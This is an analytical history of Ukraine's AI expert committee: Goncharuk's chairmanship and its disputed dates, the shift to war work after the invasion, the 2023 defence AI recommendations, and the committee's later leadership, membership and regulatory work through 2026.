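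He also regretted that the committee had removed many things from the Concept's sections on defence and cybersecurity to avoid complaints from the public. He doesn't say what they were, but this is the clearest sign that critics changed the draft. He now thought the Concept should have had one set of provisions for peacetime and another for war. He also wanted smaller countries to have "special regimes" in their privacy laws for emergencies, with rules on what happens to personal data after a war.

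This is his best proposal, because Ukrainian developers had built military systems quickly without meeting every privacy requirement, and a law can't protect people if nobody is able to follow it during an invasion. Its weakness is that governments and companies will want to keep the useful data they have collected when conditions return to normal. Goncharuk recognized this problem but did not propose a solution.

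His account of his opponents is less convincing. He says they accused him of "inhumanity" and of wanting to "subdue the world", and that some apologised privately after the invasion and admitted they had been paid to object. He says many others took openly pro-Russian positions, and he concludes that they had been Russian agents trying to stop the policy. Russia had obvious reasons to interfere, and he reports that a Russian law firm offered to write the Concept. But he names no one, and supporting Russia in 2022 does not prove that someone was working for it in 2020, or that their objections were wrong.

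These critics appear only in his account, but Iida and colleagues give the other side of the argument. They argue that AI does not benefit the public automatically, and that governments must also limit the harm it does to individuals and society. On this view, engineers cannot settle the matter alone. Engineers can explain how reliable a face recognition system is, but whether the police should use it on a crowd is a question about rights.

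Ukraine's experience also weakens the claim that regulation held back AI. The country has relied on voluntary measures and had few binding rules on AI, yet the index still rates its industry as immature. Shortages of computing power, money and people explain this better, and the war has made them worse. Goncharuk's advice was mainly for Western countries, which have more rules to cut, and it may apply better there.

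Goncharuk also wrote that activists often want to regulate the industry and protect "everything and everyone" as fully as possible. Not all rights organisations take this view. The Centre for Democracy and the Rule of Law, a Ukrainian non-profit, agreed to act as secretariat for the body set up by the 14 companies behind the voluntary code of conduct. According to Mezha.Media's *Ethical implementation of AI*, the centre says it deliberately chose a soft approach. That approach is close to what the committee had asked for in 2021.

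## When and why the committee's work changed

Goncharuk most likely stopped chairing the committee in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion moved its members from civilian policy to war work. The committee became busier again in mid-2023, first with recommendations on defence AI and then with civilian projects in education and regulation. Oleksii Molchanovskyi now chairs it, but the date of his election has not been found.

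### Three sets of dates

Goncharuk's biography, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, dates his chairmanship to 2019–2022. He signed his wartime article on Futurium as head of the committee "in 2020-2022". He sits on the business council of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, which dates his chairmanship to 2019–2023.

The two starting years probably refer to the founding order of December 2019 and the start of the committee's work in early 2020.

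The end of Goncharuk's chairmanship is harder to date. He signed an essay as head in early 2021, and the Council of Europe still listed him as head on 29 November 2021. No later official document is known to give him the title. The evidence for an end date of either 2022 or 2023 is therefore limited to short biographical notes, which he probably wrote or supplied himself.

More evidence supports 2022 as the year Goncharuk's chairmanship ended. That date fits a two-year term, and according to his own biography, he led the committee's working group on AI and security from that year. He signed the group's August 2023 paper only as head of the group. A sitting chairman would normally have used the higher title, so he had probably left the chair by then. CEPA's date could still be right if nobody held an election during the first year of the war and he formally kept the title until 2023. It could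 also be a mistake.

### Was there a pause after the Concept?

The Cabinet approved the Concept in December 2020. In 2021 the committee supported the new laboratory in Lviv and worked with Luminate, and Goncharuk was on the Council of Europe's AI committee. This work was less demanding than drafting a national policy, so the members may well have had less to do, but no known account describes a pause or slowdown in the year after the approval.

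The committee probably went through a quiet period later, judging by its increased activity in July 2023 and the lack of any known public documents from it between the invasion and that summer.

*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, covers events up to October 2024 and mentions no interruption to the committee's work. But it has only two sentences on the committee, so the omission is weak evidence that the work continued without interruption.

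### What the invasion changed

Goncharuk has described the change twice. In his wartime article, he wrote that people often asked him whether the committee was still making policy, and he answered "Certainly not." He said the committee "was urgently reorganized" to work on the country's main problem. Some members were in the trenches, while others volunteered, worked for the authorities or advised the military on modern technology, including AI.

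His example is Serhiy Yarmolenko, a lawyer and member since 2020, whom he shows in uniform at the front. Yarmolenko adds a fourth name to the three the Council of Europe listed in December 2020. His membership also suggests that the first committee was not made up entirely of engineers and company founders.

In his second account, published in 2024, Goncharuk wrote that the committee had focused on education before the invasion. It ran conferences and training sessions to teach military personnel and other agencies how AI could help with their work. Once the war began, it switched to consulting on various tasks, and some members joined the front.

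According to the first account, the committee gave up policy work, but according to the second, it gave up teaching. These could both be true if the committee wrote policy in 2020 and mostly taught in 2021. In that case, its work had already changed once before the invasion, because the Concept was finished. But Goncharuk gives no dates or attendance figures for the military training, and no other source confirms it.

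"Reorganized" may also be too strong. No order, regulation or membership list from 2022 is known, and a lawyer who enlists is not doing the committee's work. More likely, the members each found a way to help and the committee rarely met. Their advice to the military may have been valuable, but it would have been confidential, so outsiders can't judge it.

His explanation for the change is still convincing. The members were unpaid volunteers in a country fighting for survival, and an ethics code could wait. The army also needed their help because, according to CSIS, AI had not been a priority in Ukraine's defence strategy before 2022. Goncharuk wrote that the committee was at first the only government body with AI expertise. This is a slight exaggeration if he meant all of the pre-war years, since the ministry had its own AI expert group by December 2020, but officials certainly had few people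 to ask.

### Could something else explain it?

Once the Concept was complete, the committee no longer had its biggest task. This could explain a lighter workload in 2021, but not why members moved into military work a year later.

If the two-year term rule already applied, Goncharuk's term would have ended very close to the invasion. That could explain a new chairman, but not why the other members stopped making policy.

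Qualcomm bought Goncharuk's company in 2022. Goncharuk does not connect the sale with the committee, though such a sale can give a founder new duties to the buyer or more free time. He continued his public work afterward, leading the security working group.

The ministry's own AI staff grew mostly too late to have caused a change in 2022. By early 2025 the ministry had opened an AI Center of Excellence under a Chief AI Officer, Danylo Tsvok, as Odessa Journal's *Ministry of Digital Transformation Launches Ukraine's First AI Center of Excellence* reported. The centre builds AI systems for the state, including some for defence, and may have since made the ministry less dependent on volunteers.

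The invasion therefore best explains the new kind of work. It is less clear why Goncharuk left the chair, because he has given no reason and these events happened too close together for their timing to prove much.

### The 2023 defence recommendations

Goncharuk had said the committee no longer made policy, but by August 2023 part of it was doing so again. The committee's "AI + Security/Defense" working group at the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine recommended where public and private money should go over the next one to three years. Its main argument was that Ukraine's defence problem was not only hardware but also software, data and AI. The group named seven areas:

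- Ukrainian-made drones and robots, including navigation without GPS, coordinated missions and recognition of enemy equipment;
- disinformation, including the detection of bots and of hostile AI-generated material;
- logistics, from repair forecasts to robots that deliver cargo and evacuate people under fire;
- finding and clearing mines;
- cybersecurity, communications and radio intelligence;
- easier imports, licensing, battlefield testing and access to battlefield data for developers;
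- shared infrastructure, such as training datasets, test ranges, war-game simulations and data exchange between departments.

The group estimated that such systems take at least six months to develop, so it wanted the state to start at once, through grants or new bodies. It offered the committee's help in checking whether managers and engineers were qualified. It also warned that Russia had announced more than a billion dollars of investment in AI, and that without similar investment Ukraine would find it very hard to compete within two or three years.

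The list is sensible but does little to rank its items. Its seven areas contain about forty items and cover most of what an army might do with AI, but the group gave no costs and did not say what to drop if money ran short. Goncharuk had argued in 2021 that a poor country should choose a few bets. The sixth area is the most useful because data access and testing rules would help many developers at once and cost the state relatively little.

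The paper also has little on risk. It recommends face recognition, and deepfake tools for special law enforcement agencies, without proposing any limits on their use. It does not take up Goncharuk's own idea of setting rules for what happens to wartime personal data after the war.

It is unclear whether Goncharuk had a business interest in navigation without GPS in August 2023. The subject comes first under the paper's first heading and was close to what his old company had made. CEPA now describes him as chief executive of A19Lab, which develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, but its biography of him does not say when A19Lab began. Russian jamming made such navigation an obvious priority in any case. Still, he had wanted to remove anyone with a potential conflict of interest from the committee, and the paper includes no declaration of interests from the committee's 15 members.

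The state was already moving in some of these directions. The ministry had launched its Army of Drones programme in July 2022, and by the summer of 2023 it had Brave1, a platform that gives defence startups grants, military advice and testing opportunities. By September 2024 Brave1 had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million, according to CSIS. The working group had wanted this kind of support, but the sum was far smaller than the Russian figure. CSIS also found that Ukraine still had no long-term strategy for military AI, more than a year after the group's recommendations.

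### A new chairman and a wider committee

The ministry revised the committee's regulation in 2023. Molchanovskyi may have become chairman around the same time, since even by CEPA's dates, Goncharuk had left by the end of that year. This is a guess, and an interim chairman could have served between them. If Molchanovskyi did start in 2023, a two-year term would have ended in 2025, so he would have needed re-election to be chairman in 2026.

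The committee's page, as of April 2026, shows a more formal body than the one Goncharuk described. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair and heads the subgroup on AI regulation. Andrii Zablovskyi leads the subgroup on public administration, Dmytro Chumachenko the one on education, and Andrii Latysh the one on defence and security. Goncharuk had built the committee partly to keep the bureaucracy at a distance, but its secretary is now a ministry official, and so is another member, Oleh Dubno, who manages the ministry's AI unit.

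Ten of the 15 people in the 2023 defence working group are on this list, including Latysh and Zablovskyi. None of the four members known from 2020 are on it, and only one of them, Goncharuk, was in the working group. The present committee therefore seems to have grown more from people who had joined by 2023 than from the original team, although four names are a small sample.

The committee now reviews membership applications twice a year, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Join the committee team*, the online application form.

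The committee soon resumed civilian work. In November 2023 it and a Ukrainian non-profit ran a series of online training events on AI and the future of education, for which participants could earn a certificate. A month earlier, the Ministry of Digital Transformation had presented its AI regulation plan in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The white paper that followed in June 2024 lists Hordii Rumiantsev as the person responsible for it. He is now a committee member, but this does not make the white paper the committee's work.

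The committee's part in the AI glossary is much clearer. The ministry and the committee wrote the first edition together to help carry out the plan and the white paper. They chose terms that mattered for Ukraine's risk-based approach to AI or were common among specialists, and preferred definitions close to the European Union's. Ten of the first edition's 13 authors are on the committee's current list. The glossary matters because Ukraine is adapting its law to the EU's, and lawyers and engineers need to mean the same thing by "autonomy" or "risk".

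### The committee in 2026

The committee is still working, mainly as an adviser to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on regulation and education. It helped write the second edition of the glossary, which the ministry published in 2026 with 146 terms, including "vibe coding" and "AI slop". One of the glossary's two definitions of AI is still the Concept's, almost word for word. The glossary also defines artificial general intelligence, a subject Goncharuk had considered absurd for the committee to debate.

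Some members also have roles in other state projects. According to dev.ua's *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI*, the ministry is developing a national language model with the mobile operator Kyivstar, with Molchanovskyi leading the scientific work and another member, Olena Andriienko, leading the work on ethics and law. These are personal appointments, so they are better evidence that the state values the members than of what the committee does.

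Many more people in government now work on AI than in 2020. Fedorov, the minister who set up the committee, is now minister of defence. In March 2026 he announced that Tsvok and the AI centre's technical director had moved to his ministry to run a new defence AI centre called A1, as Komersant Ukrainian's *AI specialists from the Ministry of Digital Transformation have moved* reported. The defence ministry therefore has full-time staff for military AI, which took up much of the committee's attention after the invasion. The digital ministry's centre has a new Chief AI Officer, Roman Kyslyi, according to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute (2026), where he teaches.

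Lawmaking has also moved to a larger group. Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports that a working group of more than 100 people under a parliamentary committee is preparing a bill on AI. The group includes officials, members of parliament, non-profit organisations and outside experts, possibly including some members of the expert committee. In October 2026 the ministry also published guidelines on using AI in science, written with an unnamed "expert group" that may have been the committee.
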